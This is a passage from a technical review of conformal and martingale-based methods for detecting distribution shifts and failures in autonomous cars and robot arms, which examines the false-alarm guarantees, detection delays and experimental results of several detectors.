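Yang and colleagues also tried the method on a small autonomous car that steers by LiDAR, which measures distance with lasers. Reflective walls in the real environment distorted the measurements, and 55 of 236 test runs ended in a crash. In its strictest setting, the detector warned of 75% of crashes, on average 14 time steps ahead, and about 18% of its warnings were false. The two autoencoder detectors caught 86% and 98% of crashes much earlier, but about 77% of their warnings were false. An alarm on every run would have done about as well, since 181 runs (77%) had no crash.

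### Is the harmonic mean valid for neighbouring frames?

Yang and colleagues state that their false-alarm bound does not require independent p-values. They rely on Daniel Wilson's *The harmonic mean p-value for combining dependent tests* (2019), which describes the method as robust to positive dependence. Wilson's critical value comes from the Landau distribution, which approximates the average of many independent reciprocals 1/pᵢ. For six p-values and ε = 0.01, the critical value is about 0.0094.

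Goeman, Rosenblatt and Nichols (2019), in *The harmonic mean p-value*, objected that the theory does not support several of Wilson's claims. They gave a model of dependent p-values in which the method has a false positive rate of 9% at a nominal level of 5%.

Wilson's reply, *Trade-offs in model averaging using multilevel tests* (2019), accepted this figure as an important limitation but not as an error. Wilson conceded that the original statement about relaxing independence was not qualified enough. The reply gives a more precise condition: the chance that one p-value is below x, given that another is, must shrink to zero as x does. Under this condition, the method becomes accurate for very small ε, but not necessarily at 5%. Bonferroni controlled its error rate in the same model.

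Consecutive camera frames are unlikely to meet Wilson's condition. If one frame is very unusual, the next one, a twentieth of a second later, probably is too. The false-alarm rate can still be acceptable when the condition fails. For example, if all six p-values are identical, their harmonic mean equals that shared value, and the detector flags at most 0.94% of normal windows.

Vovk and Wang's results limit how high the false-alarm rate can go under any dependence between the p-values. For six p-values, the exact limit is about 3.84 times the critical value, so a critical value of 0.0094 allows a false-alarm rate of up to 3.6% per window in the worst case. Guaranteeing 1% would require a critical value of 0.0026, which may reduce detections. In later simulations by Wilson, tests with Vovk and Wang's worst-case critical values usually had less power than Bonferroni.

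A separate correction by Wilson (2019) does not affect the detector because it concerns the threshold for testing a subset of the p-values, and Yang and colleagues always test the whole window.

A single odd frame can also lower the harmonic mean enough to raise an alarm. If one frame scores higher than all 1,000 calibration images, its p-value is 1/1,001, and the harmonic mean of the six is below 0.006 even if the other five p-values are 1. That one frame is enough to raise an alarm at a threshold of 0.0094, but not at 0.0026.

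The bound also assumes that each frame's p-value is valid by itself. The 1,000 calibration images come from only about 20 traces. If all frames in a trace had the same score, a new normal trace would score higher than every calibration image with probability 1/21, and the detector would flag all its windows. The false-alarm rate would then be 4.8% instead of the nominal 1%.

Yang and colleagues measured the false-alarm rate on normal windows in clear weather, using ten random splits of the traces and values of ε from 0.01 to 0.2. On average, the rate did not exceed ε. As with CODiT, the method worked on the available data, but the proof covers fewer situations than the theorem claims.

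### From windows to whole traces

The 2024 extension of CODiT, *Out-of-distribution Detection in Dependent Data for Cyber-physical Systems with Conformal Guarantees*, combines p-values in two stages. As in CODiT, Fisher's method first combines the p-values from the draws for each sliding window. A second function then combines the window values into one value for the whole trace, which can be any length. The paper compares the false-alarm guarantees of four such functions on simulated driving: the Bonferroni method and the harmonic, arithmetic and geometric means.

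These functions suit the second stage because overlapping windows share most of their frames and so are not plausibly independent. With Vovk and Wang's factors, the merging step is valid for any dependence between windows, provided that each window's value is a valid p-value. Those values come from Fisher's method. If the 20 draws for each window were identical and all windows in a trace had the same value, doubling the arithmetic mean would give a false-alarm rate of about 23% per trace at a nominal 5%.

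The best combining function depends on how long the change lasts. If 10 of a trace's 200 windows have a p-value of 0.0001 and the others have 0.5, twice the arithmetic mean is 0.95, which is too high to raise an alarm for the brief change. Bonferroni gives 0.02 and the corrected harmonic mean about 0.016, both low enough for an alarm at 5%. The arithmetic mean is better for a mild change that lasts the whole trace.

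A combined p-value for a complete trace comes too late to stop a car, so a monitor has to recompute it as new windows arrive. Each update is another chance for a false alarm, and a bound on the false-alarm probability at one fixed time does not bound the probability of a false alarm across all updates.

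## Controlling false alarms over a continuing stream

A monitor that checks every frame of a long drive can limit false alarms in several ways. It can bound the false alarm rate per input, which is the chance that any single normal frame sets off the alarm. It can keep the average run length, the expected number of normal frames before the first false alarm, above a chosen minimum. It can also bound the probability of ever raising a false alarm, however long it runs.

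A low false-alarm rate per input does not guarantee a long average time to the first false alarm or a low chance of a false alarm during a run. If the rate is 1% per frame and frames are independent, the average time to the first false alarm is 100 frames, or five seconds at 20 frames a second. The chance of at least one false alarm in a seven-second braking run is 76%, and in an endless run a false alarm is certain.

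Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, point out that a detector cannot have both a finite average run length and a probability below 1 of ever raising a false alarm, because any chance of never raising one makes the average infinite. A long average run length can also hide frequent early false alarms. A detector that raises a false alarm on the first frame half the time, and otherwise at frame 144,000, has an average run length of about 72,000 frames, or one hour.

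### Betting on p-values

A test martingale can bound the probability of ever raising a false alarm. It is the wealth of an imaginary gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets that the data are not normal. Before each p-value arrives, the gambler chooses a nonnegative betting function f with an area of 1 under it between 0 and 1. A p-value of p then multiplies the wealth by f(p). If each p-value is uniformly distributed regardless of the earlier ones, the average multiplier equals the area under f, so the wealth stays the same on average.

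Conformal test martingales apply this idea to conformal p-values. The power martingale, which Vovk and two co-authors introduced in 2003, uses f(p) = a·p^(a−1) for some a between 0 and 1, so the wealth after n inputs is

Mₙ = a·p₁^(a−1) × a·p₂^(a−1) × … × a·pₙ^(a−1).

With a = 0.5, the multiplier is 0.5/√p, which exceeds 1 when p is below 0.25. The table shows how the wealth changes over three ordinary inputs and four strange ones.

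| Input | p-value | Multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 2.50 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 5.00 | 4.3 |
| 6 | 0.04 | 2.50 | 10.9 |
| 7 | 0.01 | 5.00 | 54 |

By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth of a test martingale ever reaches 1/α is at most α. A detector that raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. In the table, this detector raises an alarm at the seventh input.

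To see why, suppose the gambler stops betting as soon as the wealth reaches 1/α. Stopping cannot raise the average wealth above 1, because every bet was fair. If the wealth reaches 1/α with probability P, the average is at least P/α, so P is at most α. This bound holds however often the detector checks, so repeated checks need no further correction.

### CUSUM

On normal data, the wealth averages 1 only because a few paths reach very high values, while on a typical path it shrinks toward zero. With a = 0.5, its logarithm falls by about 0.19 per input, so after 1,000 normal inputs the wealth is typically around 10⁻⁸⁴. If every later p-value is 0.04, the detector needs about 215 of them to reach a wealth of 20, compared with four if it started from a wealth of 1.

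CUSUM (cumulative sum), a procedure from 1954, discards this accumulated loss. The conformal version raises an alarm when the ratio of the current wealth to its lowest value so far reaches a threshold γ. In the table, the lowest wealth is 0.35, and the wealth after the sixth input is 31 times as high, so with γ = 20 the alarm comes one input earlier. The related Shiryaev–Roberts procedure adds up the growth since every past moment instead of taking the largest.

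CUSUM gives a weaker guarantee in return. It processes at least γ inputs on average before the first false alarm. For video at 20 inputs per second, γ = 20 guarantees an average of only one second, and an average of one hour requires γ = 72,000.

### The emergency-braking detector

Cai and Koutsoukos built two martingale-based detectors for their simulated braking system. They average the power martingale over all values of the parameter a between 0 and 1, so they don't have to choose one. The average is large when many p-values are small.

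Their reconstruction-error detector draws N reconstructions of each frame from a VAE and computes a p-value for each. The N p-values give the frame a wealth Mₜ, and a CUSUM-style sum then tracks its logarithm over time:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + ln Mₜ₋₁ − δ).

The detector raises an alarm when Sₜ exceeds a threshold τ. The constant δ pulls the sum back towards zero in ordinary conditions. For example, with δ = 6 and τ = 156, each frame with a log-wealth of 20 adds 14 to the sum, so the alarm needs twelve such frames.

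The other detector uses deep SVDD, which gives only one p-value per frame. It computes the martingale's wealth over the last N frames and raises an alarm when the logarithm of that wealth exceeds τ. It uses only recent frames because Cai and Koutsoukos expect a martingale over the whole drive to keep growing even on normal frames, which resemble their neighbours.

Both detectors, built from the 8,160 training and 2,040 calibration images, were tested in 200 simulated runs. The rain setting started between 0 and 10 and began to rise after 10 to 30 frames, by 0.1 to 0.5 per frame. It stayed within the training limit of 20 in 108 runs and exceeded it in the other 92. The table gives the results for two choices of δ and τ at each N, with the median computing time.

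| Detector | False alarms in 108 normal runs | Average delay in frames | Time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE, N = 5 | 2 and 0 | 17.9 and 19.8 | 19 ms |
| VAE, N = 10 | 0 and 0 | 18.7 and 19.3 | 37 ms |
| VAE, N = 20 | 2 and 0 | 17.6 and 18.5 | 75 ms |
| Deep SVDD, N = 5 | 2 and 1 | 15.1 and 20.9 | 2.2 ms |
| Deep SVDD, N = 10 | 1 and 0 | 14.4 and 17.8 | 2.2 ms |
| Deep SVDD, N = 20 | 1 and 0 | 12.0 and 13.3 | 2.2 ms |

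Neither detector missed a rainy run at any setting. The average delays range from 0.6 to just over 1 second, during which the car travels 16 to 28 metres at its initial speed. Part of this delay may be harmless, because in 18 frames the rain setting rises only 2 to 9 points above the limit of 20.

With N = 20, the VAE detector takes 75 milliseconds to process each 50-millisecond frame, so it would be 3.5 seconds behind by the end of a seven-second run. Cai and Koutsoukos nevertheless describe both the VAE and Deep SVDD detectors as fast enough for real-time use. Deep SVDD is the better choice in this experiment because it runs faster and detects the rain sooner.

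The painted-road test used a different network, which steers the car directly from camera images taken ten times a second. The detectors had only 506 training images, from two kinds of weather and three manoeuvres. In the attacked run that Cai and Koutsoukos plot, the p-values are almost zero and the wealth becomes very large. The detectors caught every attack, but every test run contained one, so the experiment gives no false-alarm rate. Cai and Koutsoukos leave open whether an attacker could design lines that fool the steering network and the detector at the same time.

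### Why these thresholds carry no guarantee

Cai and Koutsoukos chose the thresholds in the braking experiment by searching for settings with an average delay below 25 frames, not by using Ville's inequality. They report no separate set of runs for checking the chosen settings. Even if they had fixed a threshold in advance, zero false alarms in 108 new runs would still be compatible with a true rate of up to 2.7% per run.

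The VAE detector's p-values are dependent, like CODiT's, because all N describe a single live input. If the ten p-values for a frame are identical, one normal frame in 20 will have all ten at 0.05 or less, which gives a wealth of at least 2,100. A valid martingale would reach that level with a probability of at most 1 in 2,100.

The deep SVDD detector's p-values also share one calibration set, and neighbouring windows overlap in all but one frame. Ville's inequality applies to a single continuing martingale, but the sliding window starts a new one at every frame. Even if each window were valid, the inequality would again bound only the false-alarm rate per input.

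The results suggest that the windows are not valid. With N = 20, one log-wealth threshold was 16. If the p-values in a window were independent and uniform, at most one normal window in about nine million would exceed that threshold (taking natural logarithms). The 108 normal runs contain roughly 15,000 windows, so even one false alarm would be very unlikely, but one occurred. The cause may be dependence between frames, or the way the program handles p-values of zero, which are possible because the formula omits the "+1".

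### Growing and fixed reference sets

Even if the inputs were independent, the p-values could still depend on one another through the reference set, so these martingales might not be valid. The classical conformal test martingale avoids this by adding each live input to the reference set before the next one arrives. The newest of n exchangeable scores is equally likely to take any of the n ranks, whatever the order of the earlier ones. With random tie-breaking, the p-values are exactly independent and uniform, so Ville's inequality applies.

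The drawback is that scores recorded after a change join the reference set, which makes the change harder to detect. Suppose the set holds 100 normal scores when heavy rain begins, and every rainy score is higher than all of them. The first rainy frame has a p-value of about 0.01 or less. After 100 rainy frames, half the reference set is rainy, and a new rainy frame's p-value can lie anywhere between 0 and 0.5. After about 210 rainy frames, a power martingale with a = 0.5 starts to lose wealth again, even though it is still raining.

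*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) reports 50 simulated runs with a harmful change at the start. The martingales did not grow, so they could not detect the change. When it came a little later, detection improved, but the martingales still missed it in a large share of the runs.

Keeping the reference set fixed prevents this absorption but makes the p-values dependent. With 200 calibration scores, normal live inputs will typically, by chance, outrank an average of 52% or 48% of the scores instead of 50%. The imbalance is the same for every live input, so a gambler who learns from past ranks can profit from it. At 52%, the best constant bet on the rank reaches a wealth of 20 after about 1,250 normal inputs, or roughly a minute of video.

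The example code in Hennhöfer and colleagues' software package calibrates on a fixed set, feeds the p-values into a power martingale and raises an alarm when the martingale's wealth reaches 100. They caution that Ville's bound on false alarms holds only if each bet is fair given the earlier p-values, and that their plots for fixed calibration sets are only illustrations.

### Penalising every bet

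Shaer and co-authors proposed a solution in 2026 that keeps the reference set fixed and charges the gambler for its possible imbalance. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, set out the method in detail. Let u be the share of calibration scores that are no higher than the live score, so that a strange input has a high u. A bet of size η, between −1 and 1, multiplies the wealth by

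1 + κ(η(u − ½) − |η|w).

The penalty w is the width of a band that contains the true distribution of scores with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is now the accepted chance that the band fails. The constant κ keeps the wealth from going negative. The standard choice is w = √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), which is 0.039 for n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1. With η = 1, an input whose score is higher than 90% of the calibration scores then multiplies the wealth by 1.67, and an input with a median score reduces it by 7%.

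If the band holds for the calibration set in use, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most α. Averaged over calibration sets, this probability is at most α + (1 − α)δ, which is 14.5% for α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (Kuang and Xia, 2026) gives an example in which the average rate slightly exceeds α. With five calibration scores and δ = 0.9, the rate is at least 1.22% for a nominal 1%. In the paper's simulations with normally distributed scores, the rate stayed below the nominal 5%.

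Tied scores are more dangerous. When Kuang and Xia used scores that were always 0 or 1, the released program raised a false alarm in all 5,000 runs. This does not contradict the theory, which assumes continuous scores, but an engineer whose score often hits a maximum value would need to break the ties.

The penalty also makes shifts harder to detect when the calibration set is small. For n = 20 and δ = 0.1, w is 0.27. If the scores are normally distributed and shift upwards by one standard deviation, the average u rises only from 0.50 to 0.76, so even the best constant bet loses money on average.

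### The exact law for the next rank

Kuang and Xia do without the penalty by working out exactly how the ranks depend on one another. The n calibration scores divide the line of possible scores into n + 1 gaps. Before the t-th live input arrives, count how many earlier live inputs have fallen into each gap. If the data are normal, the next one falls into a given gap with probability

(1 + past count) / (n + t).

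With three calibration scores, the first live input's score falls into each of the four gaps with probability 1/4. If it lands in the top gap, the second input's score lands there with probability 2/5 and in each of the other three gaps with probability 1/5.

The formula follows from a counting argument. Before the t-th live input, the n calibration scores and t − 1 earlier live scores divide the line into n + t intervals. The new score is equally likely to fall into any of these, whatever the order of the earlier scores. A calibration gap that already holds c live scores consists of c + 1 intervals, so the new score falls into it with probability (c + 1)/(n + t).

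Kuang and Xia prove this using the widths of the gaps. They replace each score with the share of normal inputs that score below it, which makes the scores uniform between 0 and 1. The widths of the n + 1 gaps then follow a Dirichlet distribution in which every way of dividing the interval is equally likely. Given the widths, each live input falls into a gap with probability equal to that gap's width, independently of the other live inputs. By Bayes' rule, each input that lands in a gap adds 1 to that gap's Dirichlet parameter. The gap's expected width after t − 1 inputs is the probability above.

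Ranks computed against the same calibration scores can be strongly dependent. With 99 calibration scores, a normal input has a 1/100 probability of scoring higher than all of them. If the ranks were independent, the probability of ten such inputs in a row would be 10⁻²⁰. The true probability is about 2.3 million times as high. When the first few inputs exceed every calibration score, the highest calibration score is probably low for normal data, so later inputs are more likely to exceed it too.

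The detector can use the formula to bet fairly on which gap each input will fall in. Before an input arrives, the detector assigns its own probabilities to the gaps. Afterward, it multiplies its wealth by the probability it gave the gap where the input fell, divided by the exact probability from the formula. This ratio averages 1 for normal data, so Ville's inequality bounds the probability of ever raising a false alarm, averaged over calibration sets.

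The main version (Order PRM) chooses its probabilities by betting on whether the ranks are unusually high or low, and learns the direction and size of the bet from earlier ranks. It can therefore also detect unusually low scores, such as those the β-VAE gave foggy images. Another version bets on whether the ranks lie near the middle or the ends. It nearly always detected a 50% increase in the spread of the scores within 1,000 inputs, while Order PRM almost never did. Averaging the two wealths can detect both kinds of change and keeps the guarantee.

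On small photographs with severe artificial corruptions, Order PRM reached 80% detection after 28 images with a calibration set of 20, and after 20 images with a set of 50. The penalised method did not reach 80% within 5,000 images with a set of 20, and needed 94 with a set of 50. The classical martingale with a growing reference set needed 176 images with a set of 20, and 40 with a set of 50.

The exact law still allows some absorption. Past strange inputs raise the predicted probability of further ones, so the average signal per input shrinks in proportion to (n + 1)/(n + t). With n = 1,000 calibration scores, it halves after about t = 1,000 live inputs. Later changes also take longer to detect. For a shift of two standard deviations, Order PRM took 27 inputs to reach 80% detection when the change came at input 200, and 113 when it came at input 4,000.

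### Restarting the bets

Liu and colleagues focus on changes that occur late in the stream. They keep Shaer and co-authors' penalty but divide the initial wealth among many gamblers, one for each possible starting time. Each gambler bets nothing before its starting time, so one that starts just after the change has lost nothing on the earlier normal inputs. The shares add up to 1, so the total wealth remains a valid test martingale whenever the band holds.

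Each active gambler invests in three assets: cash, a full bet that scores have risen, and one that they have fallen. Every penalised bet is equivalent to some mixture of these assets. Cover's universal portfolio, a method from investment theory, averages over all fixed mixtures, weighting each in proportion to what it would have earned. This removes several settings that users of the original method must choose, including a warm-up period and a threshold below which the detector places no bet.

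A gambler who starts later gets a smaller share of the initial wealth. The one who starts after 4,000 normal inputs has about 1/400,000 of it and must multiply that by roughly eight million to bring the total to 20 alone. This is still far more than a power martingale with a = 0.5 would have left, since its wealth would typically have fallen to about 10⁻³³⁵ by then. The share shrinks only slightly faster than 1/s for starting time s, so the expected detection delay grows roughly with the logarithm of the time of the change.

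In simulations with 1,000 calibration scores and a shift of one standard deviation after 4,000 normal inputs, the restarting detector caught 90% of changes within 72 inputs, while Shaer and co-authors' detector needed 245. Order PRM needed 113 inputs for a shift twice as large, so restarting seems to matter more than the exact law when the change comes late. With very few calibration scores, the exact law has the advantage because the restarting detector still incurs the penalty.

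The restarting method uses a lot of computing resources. Even the fast version uses memory that grows with the square of the number of inputs, and a camera produces 72,000 frames an hour.

Liu and colleagues also prove that the logarithmic delay is unavoidable for any detector that bounds the probability of ever raising a false alarm, even one given both distributions. The total false-alarm probability over all time can be at most α, so the probability of a false alarm must be very small during some late stretches. A limit on the average run length does not force this delay, because it lets the detector be equally sensitive at all times.

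### How fast a detector can be

In September 2026, Bhattacharyya and Ramdas determined the best possible delay more precisely. They also showed that, with a growing reference set, the classical martingale can be slow to detect a change. In one of their examples, the delay is almost always at least 9% of the number of normal inputs before the change, once that number is large. Averaging over several betting functions does not prevent the delay from growing linearly with that number.

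Their own method also restarts the bets at every input. It learns from earlier ranks which ranks have become more common, and reorders the ranks so that those count as high. After T normal inputs, its delay is approximately

ln T / D,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the old one. For a shift of one standard deviation in a normal distribution, D = 0.5, so after an hour of video at 20 frames a second the formula gives about 22 inputs. No detector with the same kind of false-alarm guarantee can improve on this leading term when the change comes late. If the guarantee is instead an average run length of γ, the best delay is about ln γ / D.

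Because the changes come late, the growing reference set also does little harm here. After 72,000 normal inputs, a few dozen strange ones hardly alter it. However, the result describes the limit as T grows, and the simulations used a simpler version with a fixed score. In those simulations, restarting cut the delay by a factor of up to about 350.

### What no detector can do

Kuang and Xia prove that a detector would be useless if its false-alarm bound held for every calibration set, not just on average. If its chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most α for every calibration set and every distribution of normal data, its chance of detecting any change is also at most α.

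The proof constructs a case in which the supposed change is normal. Take any calibration set and any distribution Q of changed inputs. Suppose that normal data come from Q almost all the time and, very rarely, repeat one of the calibration values. Such data could have produced the calibration set, however improbably, so the bound must apply to them. But the live inputs then look almost exactly like draws from Q, so the detector may raise an alarm on Q with probability at most α. The result does not apply to Shaer and co-authors, whose guarantee may fail for a share δ of calibration sets, or to Kuang and Xia, whose guarantee holds only on average.

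The size of the calibration set also limits an average guarantee. Suppose the calibration data come from P and all live data from Q. The detector must distinguish this case from one in which both come from Q. The live data have the same distribution in both cases, so the detector can distinguish them only by using the n calibration scores. Observing the stream for longer provides more information about Q but adds none about P.

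If normally distributed scores shift by μ standard deviations, the probability of detecting the shift is at most Φ(√n·|μ| − Φ⁻¹(1 − α)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The table gives this limit for α = 0.05.

| Calibration scores | Shift of 0.2 | Shift of 0.5 | Shift of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16% | 47% | 94% |
| 20 | 23% | 72% | 99.8% |
| 50 | 41% | 97% | over 99.9% |
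| 100 | 64% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With 20 calibration scores and a shift of 0.5, no detector that has this guarantee for every distribution can detect the change more than about 72% of the time, however long it runs. Normal live inputs before the change also provide evidence about P, so the limit matters most for changes near the start of deployment. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove a similar result for any fixed number of normal inputs before the change.

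### Video frames and independent observations

All these delay results assume independent observations, and the false-alarm bounds require at least exchangeable ones, but video frames are neither. If an unusual but harmless sign stays in view for ten frames and each has a p-value of 0.01, a power martingale with a = 0.5 multiplies its wealth by almost ten million. Ville's bound then fails, whether the reference set is fixed or growing. Weighted martingales can account for some changes in conditions, but not for the dependence between neighbouring frames.

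An engineer could feed the martingale only one frame every two seconds, which might make the scores nearly independent, but a seven-second braking run would then supply only four scores. With 1,000 calibration scores, Order PRM needed 24 observations to detect an immediate shift of one standard deviation 80% of the time. At one frame every two seconds, collecting them would take 48 seconds.

The assumptions are more plausible when each observation summarises a whole drive, and the drives are independent and take place under similar conditions. A martingale could then detect a newly scratched lens or a sensor that has moved. A delay of 24 drives might be acceptable for these faults, but it would be far too long for detecting a cloudburst.

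## Calibrating on whole robot trajectories

When a robot arm repeats one task hundreds of times, its runs can be close to exchangeable even though the moments within each run are not. Many robot monitors therefore use each whole run, or trajectory, as a single data point for calibration. They can still raise an alarm partway through a run, unlike a martingale that gets one observation per drive.

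### One number per run

The engineer records N normal runs and keeps the largest score from each, then sets the threshold q from these N maxima using the same rule as for single inputs. During a new run, the monitor raises an alarm as soon as any score exceeds q.

Some score in the new run exceeds q exactly when the run's largest score does. If the N + 1 runs are exchangeable, so are their N + 1 maxima, because the same fixed rule produces each one. The new maximum then exceeds q with probability at most ε, by the same ranking argument used for single inputs. The chance that a normal run sets off even one alarm over its whole length is therefore at most ε.

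The scores within a run can depend on one another in any way, since the proof only reorders whole runs, not the scores inside them. As with the ship tracks, repeated checking needs no correction, because the largest score so far can never fall. The resulting bound per run is much stronger than the same bound per frame, which would allow several false alarms in one braking run.

The method needs many runs, however. Each run gives only one calibration score, so an alarm at the 5% level requires at least 19 runs, no matter how many frames each contains. With exactly 19 independent runs, about 14% of calibration sets give a false-alarm rate above 10% per run.

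A single threshold also applies to the whole task, even though normal scores can differ between stages. Suppose normal scores reach 10 while a gripper closes on an object but stay below 2 while the arm carries it. The threshold will be around 10, so if the arm drops the object while carrying it and the score rises to 6, the monitor will miss the failure.

### Thresholds that follow the task

A time-varying band fixes this by comparing each score with what is usual at that point in the run. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, split the calibration runs into two groups. One group provides the mean score μₜ at each time step and a measure of spread σₜ, such as the largest deviation from the mean once the most extreme runs are left out. Each run in the other group then gets a single number,

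D = the largest value over the run of (sₜ − μₜ)/σₜ,

and the conformal threshold h comes from these numbers. The monitor raises an alarm at time t if sₜ exceeds μₜ + hσₜ. (The formula in the paper's appendix has sₜ and μₜ the other way round, which would detect unusually low scores.)

The band has the same guarantee as the constant threshold, because it only changes the number that summarises each run, and μₜ and σₜ both come from a separate set of runs. A run's score leaves the band at some point exactly when D exceeds h. If the mean during carrying is 1 and the spread is 0.5, the dropped object gets D = 10. A score of 10 during grasping, where the mean is 8 and the spread is 2, gets only D = 1.

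Only the runs used to set h count towards the minimum of 19. If 30% of the runs are used to estimate the mean and spread, a 5% level requires about 28 runs in total.

### Disagreement between successive plans

Many recent robot policies, the learned components that choose a robot's actions, plan a short sequence of actions, carry out the first few and then plan again, so successive plans overlap. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes STAC, a detector first published in 2024 that measures how much the distribution of planned actions changes between successive plans over the time steps they share. The change is large if, for example, the robot first plans to pass an obstacle on the left and then on the right. STAC adds up these changes over the run and compares the total with a constant threshold set from successful runs.

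STAC can miss a robot that stalls while repeating the same plan, because its actions stay consistent. Agia therefore combines STAC with a vision-language model that watches the video and judges whether the task is progressing. In tests on simulated and real robots, the two together detected over 97% of failures by diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers.

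Xu and colleagues tested STAC without the vision-language model on four simulated tasks. The table gives results for ordinary conditions, with times in simulation steps. Accuracy is a weighted average of the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs not flagged.

| Task | Average successful run | Constant threshold: accuracy, alarm time | Time-varying band: accuracy, alarm time |
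|---|---|---|---|
| Put a square nut on a rod | 151 | 0.38, 352 | 0.76, 119 |
| Pass a hammer between two arms | 469 | 0.43, 655 | 0.45, 313 |
| Assemble a tool frame | 480 | 0.26, 662 | 0.37, 295 |
| Move a can to a small bin | 116 | 0.31, 384 | 0.22, 306 |

With the constant threshold, the average alarm came well after a successful run would have ended, by which time a simple timer could have flagged the run as overdue. The band raised alarms earlier in all four tasks, both with and without the camera moving up by 10 cm during the run. But it reduced accuracy in three of these eight settings, including a drop from 0.26 to 0.05 for the can task with the moved camera.

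STAC also has to sample 256 plans at every step, which took 1.45 seconds in these tests. Xu and colleagues considered this too slow for their real robots.

### Detecting failures from successful runs alone

Xu and colleagues' own detector, FAIL-Detect, works with any score that needs no failure data. It monitors policies trained by imitation learning, which copy human demonstrations. The new score they propose, logpZO, uses a network f trained on observations from successful demonstrations to turn each observation O into random noise. The detector computes

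Z = O + f(O), with score ‖Z‖².

Z should look like a draw from a standard normal distribution when the observation is familiar, and its squared length tends to be larger when the observation is unfamiliar. The calculation takes about 0.04 seconds per step. In the examples shown, alarms coincide with visible events such as the nut slipping out of the gripper.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. With the best score for each setting, it averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the best score differed between settings and an engineer would have to choose one in advance. Of the nine scores tested, logpZO came first most often, in 9 of 16 accuracy comparisons in simulation and 7 of 12 on hardware.

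In the hardware tests, two robot arms folded a towel or cleaned up a spill. Each of the eight settings used 12 to 23 successful runs to set the width of the band, and five had fewer than the 19 needed for the chosen 5% level. With 12 runs, any threshold no higher than the largest calibration value gives an expected false-alarm rate of at least 1/13, or 7.7%, per run. The simulations used at least 70 runs to set the width, which is enough for the 5% level.

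Xu and colleagues also changed the starting conditions by crumpling the towel and putting an unfamiliar spatula beside it, or by giving the robot a green towel instead of a white or grey one. With a band calibrated on ordinary runs, most scores performed worse, and some flagged almost every successful run. Xu and colleagues suggest that many of these successes were slow or jerky enough to count as failures. They also tried calibrating on successful runs from the new conditions, but this requires knowing about the change and collecting such runs before the monitor is useful.

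### Cable handling with 14 normal runs

Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, monitored a two-armed robot plugging in cables in a data centre while a technician controlled it from more than 7,000 miles away. Their detector uses a world model, a network that predicts the robot's next observations from its recent observations and actions. The model learns only from normal runs and outputs an uncertainty estimate with each prediction. The score is this uncertainty smoothed over 50 time steps, and each run is represented by its highest score.

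After training, only 14 normal runs were left. Ward and colleagues split them at random 32 times, each time using seven for calibration and seven for testing. They set the nominal false-alarm rate at 15% per run. They tested detection on nine failed runs, most of them with a dropped cable.

| Score | Normal runs flagged | Failed runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| World-model uncertainty | 12.1% | 95.1% |
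| World-model prediction error | 11.7% | 87.5% |
| logpZO | 13.2% | 91.3% |
| Autoencoder reconstruction error | 19.4% | 45.8% |
| Random numbers | 44.7% | 25.7% |

In one example, the uncertainty rose before the cable dropped, but Ward and colleagues report no average detection times. With only nine failed runs, the difference between 95% and 91% is less than half a run.

In the last row, random numbers flagged 44.7% of normal runs, which is unexpectedly high. When seven of the 14 runs are chosen at random and the threshold is their largest score, a test run exceeds it with probability exactly 1/8, or 12.5%, for any score without ties. The top three rows fit this. Ward and colleagues suggest that the calibration and test data may come from different distributions because the data set is so small. But randomly splitting the same 14 runs makes the calibration and test runs exchangeable, and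 chance is unlikely to produce such a large gap over 32 splits. The way the thresholds were calculated or applied seems a more likely cause.

Ward and colleagues then average the 32 thresholds, which loses the exact bound. A run can exceed the average threshold while exceeding only a few of the 32 separate ones, so their individual guarantees do not carry over. The effect depends on how normal scores are distributed:

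- If high scores become steadily rarer over the range where the thresholds fall, as in the upper tail of a bell curve, averaging reduces the false-alarm rate.
- If normal scores crowd just below a ceiling, a few low thresholds can pull the average below most of them. In the most extreme case, averaging over all 3,432 possible splits would give a threshold that 8 in 15 normal runs exceed.

The median threshold would be safer, since the bound then weakens only to 2ε, as it does for the median of several p-values. But the simplest solution is to calibrate once on all 14 runs. Setting the threshold at the second-largest score would give a false-alarm rate of at most 2/15 (13.3%) per run, without averaging.

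### Learning from failed runs

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions, so one model can attempt many tasks. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) monitors these models with a small network that reads their internal representation of each action. The network trains on both failed and successful runs, so it is more a failure classifier than an OOD detector, and conformal prediction only sets its alarm threshold.

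The training labels show whether a run failed but not when. Training therefore pushes the highest score in a failed run above the highest score in a successful one. It also finds the sharpest rise in a failed run's score and pushes the average score after that point above the average before it.

On a real arm, Park and colleagues' monitor had a balanced accuracy of 0.97 on familiar tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, it reached 0.91 with cubes and 0.97 with kitchen objects, compared with 0.66 and 0.84 for logpZO. It did worse on unfamiliar tasks in VLABench, a simulated benchmark, where it reached 0.71. All these figures are averages over nominal false-alarm rates of 15%, 20% and 25% per run, which would be high for a robot in regular use.

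The benefit of a time-varying band depended on the model being monitored. Replacing a constant conformal threshold with a band raised balanced accuracy on unfamiliar simulated tasks from 0.70 to 0.89 for the model π₀, but made almost no difference for OpenVLA.

On the same simulated tasks, alarms preceded the start of the failure by an average of 2% to 8% of the run's length. Another AI model, GPT-5.2, marked the start of each failure from the complete video, and human raters agreed with 91% of its judgements in a sample.

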